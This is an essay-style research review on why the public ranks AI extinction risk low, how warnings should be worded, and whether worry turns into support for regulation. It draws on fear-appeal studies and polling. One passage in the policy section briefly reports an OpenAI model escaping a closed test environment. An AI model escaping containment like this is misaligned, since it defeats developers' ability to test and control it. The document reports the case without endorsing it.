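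This is what one would expect if disbelief was the main obstacle. People became more frightened and took the danger more seriously, whereas if they were avoiding thoughts of death, at least some of them should have responded with denial. But the comparison is loose. Focus groups are small, and the second script also differed in other ways, such as openly admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. Nobody died in the incident, so it may have made a catastrophe more believable without reminding people much of their own death.

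The reasons people give for rejecting warnings also tend to be about plausibility. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, an analysis of responses to the Center for AI Safety's statement, found that some people objected to treating AI as a threat equal to nuclear war or pandemics. Someone who argues that nuclear war is more dangerous is hardly avoiding the thought of mass death. But people don't always know their own motives, and someone pushing away a frightening thought would probably also give a respectable reason for rejecting the warning.

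### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026, the public heard about AI extinction on a larger scale than any researcher could have arranged. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post viewed more than 110 million times. Axios reports that the warning became much more explosive when Evan Hubinger, the leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed it. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

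This story caused what Axios called an online panic. If people generally turned away from reminders of death, it should have been hard to spread. Polls published later that month still found high levels of concern about human survival, and liberals had become much more worried than in 2023.

Low perceived likelihood explains this fairly easily. The median American had put the chance of extinction from all causes at 5% within about a century. Someone who believed that and then heard an expert inside a leading AI company put the chance from AI alone at over 10% within ten years had a good reason to worry more. The warnings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe.

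Conservatives' concern hardly changed, and fear of death doesn't obviously explain why, since people of all political views are supposed to have it. Loyalty to Trump, who had dismissed the warnings, explains the difference without appealing to fear of death, though a terror management theorist could say that conservatives were defending their worldview.

Many people also dismissed Hubinger's post as a publicity stunt, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. PauseAI argues that people find such explanations comforting, and some probably did. But people also have good reason to be suspicious when a company's employees say, just before a share sale, that its product is powerful enough to end the world.

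Attention is nevertheless weak evidence against avoidance. Trippenbach and colleagues expected a bold warning to catch people's attention before they dismissed it, so a large audience is consistent with their argument. A view on X, the social network where Coxon posted, means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views. Polls have a different weakness, because they bring the subject up. A respondent who avoided every article on AI extinction for two weeks could still truthfully say the idea was very concerning.

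A fall in interest over the following months would not be enough to show avoidance either, since people lose interest in almost every news story. If people are avoiding thoughts of death, they should lose interest in extinction faster than in equally prominent AI stories that don't involve a threat to their lives, such as a wave of layoffs. The clearest evidence would come from following the same people over time to see whether those most frightened by the warning were later the least willing to read about extinction.

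### An experiment that could decide

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying whether an AI harm is deadly and whether it is familiar. Participants would each read one of four messages:

| | People die | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | AI errors in cars and hospitals kill thousands of people a year | AI puts a third of workers out of a job |
| Unfamiliar harm | AI kills everyone | AI takes permanent control of the world, but people live on in comfort |

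All four messages would be equally long, come from the same expert and give the same 10% chance of the harm happening within 20 years. Otherwise people might react to the source or the date instead of the harm.

The first stage would check whether the extinction message brings death to mind. Half of the participants would complete word fragments immediately after reading, and half after ten minutes of a demanding task. If the message does bring death to mind, its readers should produce more death-related words than people who read about AI taking control. The standard account predicts a larger difference after the delay, while the results of Rife and colleagues suggest a larger one immediately. Finding no difference at either point would seriously weaken the avoidance explanation. Finding one would not be enough to establish it, because reading about killing may make death-related words easier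 to think of without frightening anyone.

The second stage would use new participants to test whether people avoid thoughts of death. Half would first write about a personal quality they are proud of, and half about an ordinary day. If self-esteem protects people from anxiety about death, the first group should have less need to avoid such thoughts. They should not write about times when they felt in control, because doing so was enough to remove the effect of the robot threat in the Chinese experiments.

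Participants would read one of the four messages and then choose one of five articles to read next, only one of which continued the subject. The researchers would record the choice and the time spent reading before asking how concerned participants were and how likely they thought the harm was, since these questions would force people to think about the harm. They would ask the same questions again a week later. Two extra groups would read the extinction message, one with an account of a real incident added and the other with a useful action the reader could take.

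| Explanation | Who turns away or worries less | What should change this |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of death thoughts | Readers of both deadly messages turn away, most of all from extinction | Writing about a source of pride |
| Low perceived likelihood | Readers turn away from whichever harm they find least believable | The real incident |
| Unfamiliarity and distance | Readers turn away from both unfamiliar harms, even if nobody dies | The real incident, even if perceived likelihood stays the same |
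| Scope insensitivity | Extinction worries readers little more than thousands of deaths do | None of the additions |
| Nothing to be done | Readers turn away from harms they feel powerless to prevent | The useful action |

The most informative result would be the effect of writing about a source of pride. If people avoid the extinction message because it makes them think about death, this writing should bring more people back to that message than to the one about AI taking control. A better mood alone might make people readier to read about anything unpleasant, including AI taking control.

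Detecting that difference would take a large sample. Suppose it is 0.2 standard deviations, roughly half the effect that Chen and colleagues advise replicators of mortality salience studies to assume. The comparison involves four groups, so for an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of people $n$ in each group must satisfy

$$0.2 = 2.8 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which gives 784. With eight main groups and two extra ones, the second stage would need about 7,800 people, fewer than the 10,800 in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi.

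If people avoided both messages about death, and writing about a source of pride made no difference, they might simply dislike grim reading. If the writing reduced their avoidance of the extinction message but not of the story about AI taking control, that would be hard to explain without the fear of death.

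## How should warnings about extinction be worded?

Warnings about extinction should probably state the danger plainly and then name an action that readers believe could help. Frightening messages usually persuade people a little, and they persuade more when they also suggest something people can do. But most of the evidence comes from health campaigns, where people can protect themselves by quitting smoking or getting a vaccine. Nobody can prevent human extinction through personal choices like these, and researchers have barely tested how people respond to warnings about it.

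### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, to explain why such messages sometimes fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied the model to environmental and technological hazards.

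According to the model, people who read a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they can take it. If they think they can prevent the harm, they try to control the danger, as when someone who fears skin cancer buys sunscreen. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by denying the threat, refusing to think about it, or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

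In Witte's model, once the perceived threat is high enough to hold people's attention, they act against the danger as long as their perceived efficacy is greater than the perceived threat. When threat overtakes efficacy, which Witte calls the critical point, they turn to managing their fear instead. Making a message more frightening helps until people reach that point and makes them more defensive afterwards. But nobody can measure perceived threat and perceived efficacy in the same units, so campaigners can't use the model to predict when a message will be too frightening.

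Witte's example of a threat that seemed too small is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials said 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and inexpensive, but few people responded, because they assumed the levels in their own homes were low. Witte puts nuclear reactor accidents, which people dread and know little about, among the hazards with high threat and low efficacy. After Chernobyl, pollsters asked people living near two French nuclear power stations what they wanted to know. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

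Different people would need different warnings about AI. Ruth, who puts the chance of extinction at 2%, is probably like the radon households, and telling her whom to call won't help until she takes the threat more seriously. The voters who thought extinction likely but didn't treat AI as a top issue already see a threat. If Witte is right, they need a reason to think something can be done, and another frightening message might make them more defensive.

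One part of the model fits AI badly. Witte classes angry protests by a reactor's neighbours, like denial, as a way of controlling fear. But individuals can do little to prevent extinction except put pressure on governments and companies, so protest may be the closest they can get to a protective step like wearing sunscreen. Coleman and colleagues' results suggest that Americans already believe governments could provide a remedy, but they may doubt that they could get a government to adopt it.

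### How well do frightening messages work?

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none. The frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average $d$ of 0.29. With an effect of that size, the average person who got the frightening message would be closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

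Messages with an efficacy statement, which assured people that the recommended action would work or that they could take it, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. Efficacy statements therefore help, as Witte's model predicts, but frightening messages also worked without them, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired.

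That finding may not hold for warnings about extinction. Witte notes that when a message leaves out efficacy, people rely on what they already believe. Smokers know that quitting would help, but hardly anyone knows of a comparable remedy for the risk from AI. A warning about AI that doesn't offer one could therefore have an effect smaller than 0.21. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45.

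Making a moderately frightening message very frightening seems to achieve little. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, the extra fear changed the message's effect by −0.05 on average, though the true figure could plausibly be between −0.34 and 0.24. Messages that asked people to do something once worked better than those that asked them to change a habit permanently (effects of 0.43 and 0.21). A campaign about AI might therefore do better to ask people for one phone call to a politician than for years of activism.

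These comparisons are between different experiments, so the messages with efficacy statements may also have been better in other ways. Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics argue that they trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. It is also easier to change what people say than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and its frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

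### Messages that mention death

Jamie Goldenberg and Jamie Arndt applied terror management theory to health messages in *The Implications of Death for Health* (2008). In their terror management health model, as in the general theory, people who are consciously thinking about death may either deny a danger or act against it. Arndt and Goldenberg say in *Where Health and Death Intersect* (2017) that people act if they have the resources to cope and believe the action will work. So far, their advice is the same as Witte's.

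They disagree with Witte about what happens later. Once distal defences take over, the model predicts that people will protect their self-esteem even when doing so harms their health. *Can death be good for your health?* (Goldenberg, 2022) describes a 2004 experiment with women whose self-esteem depended partly on having a tan. Immediately after a reminder of death, they were more interested in sunscreen than women who had thought about something else, but after a distraction they were less interested.

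Confidence in the remedy may not help with this delayed reaction. Cooper, Goldenberg and Arndt (2010), in *Examining the Terror Management Health Model*, found that such confidence affected people's plans to prevent skin cancer after a conscious reminder of death, but not after a nonconscious one. Applied to AI, the model implies that a warning could at first persuade a programmer who takes pride in building AI systems, but leave them keener on AI an hour later.

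There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. The sunscreen experiment depended on a reminder of death followed by a distraction, and large replications have failed to find the best-known effect of that procedure. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions using the 89 samples in which the message contained the word "death". They concluded that the data did not support them. These are the average effects:

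| When researchers measured the effect | Message mentioned death | Message did not |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 0.16 (70 samples) | 0.34 (124 samples) |
| 1 to 14 days later | 0.79 (5 samples) | 0.02 (18 samples) |
| More than 14 days later | 0.35 (14 samples) | 0.46 (13 samples) |

The table supports the theory a little more than Tannenbaum and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They counted two averages as different only if their confidence intervals did not overlap, which is stricter than an ordinary significance test. By an ordinary test, the same-day difference between 0.16 and 0.34 is unlikely to be due to chance, and it fits the idea that people at first deny a threat that reminds them of death. But messages that mention death may also deal with harder subjects, which could explain the difference, and a regression analysis led Tannenbaum and colleagues to the same conclusion.

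Messages did have a negative average effect (−0.11) when they both mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, although the true effect could easily be zero. In the debate about AI, the people closest to this situation are those who build it, and Yoshua Bengio's long reluctance to think about the danger fits the pattern. For everyone else, the evidence suggests that mentioning death might weaken a warning at first but is unlikely to reverse its effect.

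### Lessons from climate change

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether dire warnings persuade people. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg, 2011) proposed that such warnings conflict with the belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by denying or discounting global warming. Two experiments by Feinberg and Robb Willer supported the idea. In one, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences before researchers measured their scepticism about climate change. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest on sentences with the opposite meaning.

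With about 22 people in each group, a difference had to be at least 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The idea is still relevant to AI, because extinction would be about as unjust as an event can be, killing billions of people who had no part in building the technology. If Feinberg is right, some people will deny the danger because of that injustice, whether or not they fear their own death.

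Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned participants to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary text. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-screening task. For each page a participant completed, the researchers paid for a real tree to be planted.

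The doom message, which was designed to arouse negative emotions, increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other message. But it seemed to reduce the number of trees people planted. Vlasceanu and colleagues suspect that the length of the exercises was partly responsible, because those that reduced tree planting were also the longest and participants may have wanted to finish. Some of the reductions remained after they adjusted for time. The doom message also lowered support for climate policy among people who were sceptical about climate change.

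Sharing a post takes seconds, and people may do it to show their own alarm, so the huge audience for Jacob Coxon's warning is poor evidence that it led people to do anything harder. The reaction of climate sceptics may matter more for warnings about AI. Participants' belief in climate change averaged almost 86 out of 100, and the messages worked mainly on people who weren't sceptics. Far fewer people are convinced that AI could cause extinction, so a campaign about AI will reach many more doubters.

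Other approaches worked slightly better for raising belief and policy support. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support by 2.6 points. Vlasceanu told Anthropocene Magazine (*The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences*, 2024) that the most useful topics for uncertain people are the effects on their region, and on their children within a couple of decades, and the usefulness of collective action.

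### Tests with AI

The Harvard event in March 2026 tested a blunt message. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

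*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

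The audience was self-selected, and another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of those 40 had changed their estimates, the average rise would have been about four points instead of six. The survey also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from any pressure people felt to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

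The survey also didn't test whether people would do anything about the risk. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but agreeing with a statement takes even less effort than sharing a post.

Some critics blame alarm about AI on language that makes it sound human, for example by saying that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this with 718 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants read seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest videos. Half of the versions used human-like language, and the others replaced phrases like "how they think" with ones like "the mechanisms behind them".

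Describing AI in human-like language made little or no difference to what people thought about it, including whether humans might lose control of it. Campaigners probably don't need to worry much about saying that an AI "wants" something. But the texts were neutral explanations, so human-like language might still matter in a warning about an AI that tries to kill people.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control was inconclusive, which is surprising given the subject of the articles. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing and control before and after the reading, which could explain part of any change in the answers. They used identical wording both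 times for the question about society, and that result was by far the strongest.

If Witte is right, the loss of confidence in testing matters, because safety testing is one of the main remedies people propose for dangerous AI. A warning that makes readers doubt it may both raise the perceived threat and lower perceived efficacy, the combination most likely to make people turn away. A writer who thinks current tests are inadequate should say so, but it would help to add what might work better.

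### Do worries compete?

Campaigners might hesitate to talk about jobs if doing so made people worry less about extinction. Elke Weber, who co-wrote the 2013 survey of risk perception, has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one hazard makes them worry less about others. The idea draws on research with Argentine farmers, who became less concerned about political risks when they had more reason to worry about the climate, even though the political risks had not changed.

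The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Weber and colleagues found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but did not worry less about it. People's attention may therefore be limited even if their capacity for worry isn't. A story about layoffs can push a story about extinction off the front page without making readers less afraid of extinction.

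Worries about different AI harms usually seem to rise together. Someone who learns of a new way AI could be dangerous has little reason to think it safer in other ways. In the study by Travis M., people who worried more about one AI harm tended to worry more about the rest, though this may be because anxious people worry about everything. But American concern about both jobs and extinction also rose between 2024 and 2026, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about immediate harms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once argued that such warnings do reduce it, has publicly said he was wrong. The catastrophe articles in the experiment by Hou and colleagues also barely changed people's views on whether AI will replace workers.

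All of this evidence is about whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about other harms. Campaigners who want to lead with jobs need to know whether talk of jobs makes people more or less concerned about extinction. If worries about different AI harms do rise together, talk of jobs should make people slightly more concerned about extinction. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, though one would be inexpensive.

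### Blunt or indirect?

One argument for leading with jobs and children is that people already care about them. They were the strongest themes in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, and extinction was the weakest. Vlasceanu similarly advises talking about children and local effects. A 1965 study by Powell, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, may show the same pattern. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.84 when they described a threat to the listener's family, 0.01 for a threat to the nation, and −0.52 for a threat to the listener. Each figure is based on fewer than 30 people, so these results could easily be due to chance.

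Soares takes the opposite view and has urged people who fear extinction to say so openly and with conviction. On this view, someone who brings up extinction apologetically, or hides it behind a more respectable worry, teaches listeners that the belief is embarrassing. The public may also be readier for plain language than campaigners assume. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which uses the word "extinction". That figure probably overstates their conviction, since people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

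Campaigners who favour blunt warnings about extinction have another argument, which doesn't depend on psychology. People persuaded by such a warning may support a halt to the development of more powerful AI, which Soares favours and which would slow job losses as well as reduce the risk of extinction. People who hear only about the threat to jobs may instead support retraining, unemployment benefits or a tax on automation, none of which would make a superintelligent AI any safer.

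The argument is sound, but it assumes that the blunt message persuades enough people. The available tests don't settle this, because Trippenbach and colleagues only ranked messages against one another, and the Harvard survey measured changes of mind among people who were already alarmed. To find out, researchers would have to give randomly chosen members of the public either a blunt or an indirect warning, then check weeks later who had acted on it.

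Campaigners can also combine the two in one message. Engagious rewrote a warning around a real incident, which gave people something concrete and still dealt with catastrophe. This answers the complaint that extinction is too remote, and it doesn't hide the risk.

### The honesty objection

Citing one harm to win support for acting on another can be dishonest even if every sentence is true. Suppose a campaign group wants strict limits on AI because it believes AI will probably kill everyone, but privately expects the limits to save very few translators' jobs. If the group tells Daniel, the translator, to support the limits because AI threatens his work, it misleads him about what they would do. It also gives him no chance to judge its real reason, which he might reject.

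Defenders of the indirect approach could compare it to a doctor who wants a teenager to stop smoking and talks about bad breath instead of lung cancer. Few people would object to the doctor's approach, which is honest because quitting does improve a smoker's breath and the doctor isn't keeping cancer a secret. By the same standard, a group could honestly talk to Daniel about jobs if it expected its policy to protect them and was open about its fear of extinction. Many people sincerely worry about both harms, and they aren't deceiving anyone when they mention the one that matters more to their listener.

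Dishonesty could also backfire. Witte lists feeling manipulated as one way people reject a warning, and many people already suspected that Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction was a publicity stunt. If a campaign about jobs turned out to be about extinction, critics would have much better grounds for that kind of suspicion.

Blunt warnings should also match what the speaker believes. Soares evidently believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so he is being honest when he says so. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would mislead people by repeating the book's title, even if it persuaded them. Research on efficacy suggests that a message will probably be more persuasive if it promises that a phone call to a politician can make a difference, but campaigners should promise this only if they have reason to think it's true.

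### What each explanation would advise

How best to word a warning depends on why people rank extinction low in the first place.

| Why extinction ranks low | What a warning should do | Evidence for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| People think it unlikely | Explain how it could happen, with real incidents and expert estimates | Engagious's focus groups found a real incident persuasive; estimates rose slightly at Harvard |
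| People don't feel its scale | Describe particular people who would die, and compare extinction directly with smaller harms | Weak: comparing extinction with a threat to one city did not change priorities in Coleman and colleagues' experiment |
| It seems unfamiliar and distant | Connect it with events happening now and with the reader's own children | Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 points in the test by Vlasceanu and colleagues |
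| People avoid thoughts of death | Say less about dying and more about what people could protect | Mixed: messages that mentioned death had smaller same-day effects in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, but still worked |
| People think nothing can be done | Ask for one specific action and explain why it could work | The strongest: efficacy statements went with an effect of 0.43 instead of 0.21 |

Some of this advice conflicts. Describing the people who would die should help readers who don't feel the scale of extinction, but it would be the worst approach for readers who are avoiding thoughts of death. Citing real incidents makes the danger more believable, which is a disadvantage if people reject the warning because it frightens them. Asking for a specific action conflicts with none of the other advice. It would do little for people like Ruth, who think extinction very unlikely, but it probably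 wouldn't put them off.

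## Does worry about jobs or extinction turn into support for policy?

Most Americans support safety rules for AI, and the support is too wide to come only from people who fear extinction. Worry about jobs or distrust of AI companies could explain much of it, but nobody seems to have shown that either does. Few voters treat AI as one of their most important issues, so legislators are under less pressure than one would expect from such wide support.

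### Slowing down or stopping

A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News similarly reported from its own poll that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

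Yet other polls have found clear majorities for a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% favoured temporarily pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports 64% support for an immediate pause. The institute is a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in 2023, but Verasight's similar figure suggests that the institute's views don't fully explain its result.

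The two groups of polls differ mainly in the alternatives they offered. The best evidence of this is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It made respondents choose one policy from each pair, and two of the pairs included a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's.

| Poll | Way of stopping development | Alternative | Share who chose to stop |
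|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | Opposing the pause | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

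The ban lost two-thirds of its support when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, once people could choose data centres with guardrails. So most people who support a pause seem to want somebody to check the systems, and would accept checks without a pause.

In the same survey, however, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If no company can do that yet, this condition amounts to a pause on superintelligence, with about four times the support of the ban. Agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing between policies, which probably raised the figure. People may also assume that companies could demonstrate control. An executive who expects to do so and a campaigner who thinks nobody can would both agree with the statement.

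### Costs and China

Support for safety rules stays high even when pollsters mention a cost. Quinnipiac's 86% is higher than the 71% who supported mandatory safety testing in the AI Policy Institute's survey, which didn't set that policy against an alternative. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid mistakes, even if breakthroughs came later. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found the lowest support, with 59% wanting strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanting minimal regulation to promote innovation. But "strict regulation" goes further than "independent safety standards".

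These questions may not describe much of a sacrifice, though. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans thought in late September that AI was developing too quickly. For them, slower development is a benefit. A harder question would mention a loss they would feel, such as a five-year delay to a cancer treatment or a fall in the value of their pension.

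Competition with China is the downside of slowing AI that politicians mention most. Donald Trump opposed a slowdown because it might give China an advantage, according to Fortune. Most of the public doesn't appear to agree. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Slightly under half of Americans told the Associated Press-NORC Center that competing with China should be a very important aim of AI policy.

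However, many people who want AI developed carefully also want the United States to lead. In a Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, while 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security. People could answer the Fox News question without choosing between these goals, because its wording didn't include the claim that a careful country would fall behind. Opponents of a slowdown make that claim, and support could drop if voters came to believe them.

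Rivalry with other countries can also increase support for some rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of controlling exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries (72% to 61%) and of testing the most capable models for national security (65% to 56%). Only 55% of voters overall supported coordinating with allies on standards. That is a problem for supporters of a long pause, which would probably need an agreement with both allies and China.

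### Policies for each worry

Governments can respond to job losses by replacing people's income, retraining them or limiting automation. They can reduce the risk of extinction by testing AI systems before release, blocking dangerous ones or pausing development.

Worry about jobs doesn't make people eager to protect jobs by law. In *The Argument*'s poll of registered voters, Jain found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI caused some of the widespread problems people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, doubted that this support was firm, because one person might picture a payment of $15,000 and another $50,000.

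Safety rules get more support, even though fewer people worry about extinction. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% support letting the federal government block a risky one. The AI Policy Institute's survey found 71% support for safety testing, but 16% were unsure, whereas Verasight's figures for independent review include no undecided respondents. Excluding the unsure respondents raises the institute's figure to about 85%, so the two surveys largely agree.

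| Policy | Effect on job losses | Effect on extinction risk | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs guarantee or basic income | Replaces lost jobs or income | None | Voters would back it if AI caused widespread harm (Jain) |
| Ban on automation in an industry | Prevents some | Very little | Voters oppose it in most industries (Jain) |
| Independent review before deployment | Very little | Reduces it if reviewers can find the danger | 89% (Verasight) |
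| Federal power to block a risky system | Little, unless "risky" covers the economy | Reduces it if officials act in time | 80% (Verasight) |
| Pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | Prevents some while it lasts | Reduces it while it lasts | 67% (Verasight) |

The pause is the only one of these policies that should appeal strongly to people with either worry. Ruth, the payroll clerk who puts the chance of extinction at 2%, could support it because AI that does most tasks better than people would probably do payroll better too. Someone who fears extinction could support it because such a system might escape human control. Verasight described the technology only by how well it performs tasks, so its 67% may include many people like Ruth.

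Review before release, the most popular policy in the table, would not stop a model from doing damage while its developer is still testing it. This happened in the Hugging Face incident, when an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment. Some people therefore want governments to be able to stop a training run, but pollsters have mostly asked about release.

A law can also address both worries by combining measures. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to compare unregulated data centres with ones whose AI systems would be subject to safety requirements, protections against extreme risks and job protections such as retraining. Voters preferred the regulated data centres by 73% to 6%, but the result can't show whether the safety measures or the job protections attracted them.

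### Which worry predicts support?

The evidence is limited and correlational. In CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), a survey of 2,500 adults in March, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want to restrict it. Expecting job losses may lead people to favour restrictions, or people who dislike AI may give the more negative answer to both questions. The comparison leaves out extinction, so it can't show which worry better predicts support.

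Worry about extinction can't explain all of the support for AI regulation. In April 2026, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Two months later, 78% of likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Even if everyone who feared extinction supported the standards, another 33% of voters supported them without that fear. Concern about jobs, at 76%, is common enough to cover nearly all of the support, though this doesn't show that it causes the support. The two surveys covered different groups of people, but the gap between 45% and 78% is too big for that to matter much.

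Comparing the two parties, more worry about jobs doesn't go with more support for safety testing. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing their job or hours because of AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release.

Younger people worry more about their own jobs than older people do, but only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required federal review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Younger voters are also less likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 41% of those under 35 compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Perhaps general unease about AI affects support for policy more than worry about one's own job does.

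Distrust of AI companies may also lead people to support policy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Decoder reports that 15% of respondents in Anthropic's large survey trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about building and deploying AI. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to replace human workers, and as many thought they were trying to give themselves more power. Someone who expects neither mass unemployment nor extinction could still want outsiders to check the work of companies they distrust.

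An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning people to read about AI layoffs, extinction or a company hiding its test results, then asking them all whether they support the same bill. No experiment seems to have compared worry about jobs with worry about extinction in this way. The jobs message did best in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but that doesn't settle the question, because someone moved by it might ask for retraining rather than safety rules.

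### Why popular rules may not become law

Most Americans think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI, but Congress has not yet acted on that view. The share rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Only 13% thought the government was doing enough.

Trippenbach and colleagues put much of the blame on low issue priority. They cite a 2016 study by Jason Barabas for the claim that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public doesn't rank an issue highly. They also cite research on civil rights, climate and gun rights in which political action followed campaigns that made an issue more prominent. It is hard to tell cause from effect in this kind of evidence, because politicians who take up an issue also draw public attention to it.

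It is still plausible that support for AI safety standards has less influence on politicians because few voters prioritize AI. About 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards, but only about 6% of respondents in *The Argument*'s poll put AI among their top two issues. A senator who votes against the standards is far more likely to lose votes among that 6% than among other supporters of the standards, and some of the 6% would never have voted for that senator anyway. Their votes could matter in a close race, but voters who care more about health care or prices will usually get more attention.

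Organised opponents of AI regulation can influence policy without public concern. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the influence of technology companies and to several super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that aim to elect legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI. They see these groups as copying the cryptocurrency industry's political success. Supporters of regulation can organise too. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2012 study that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945.

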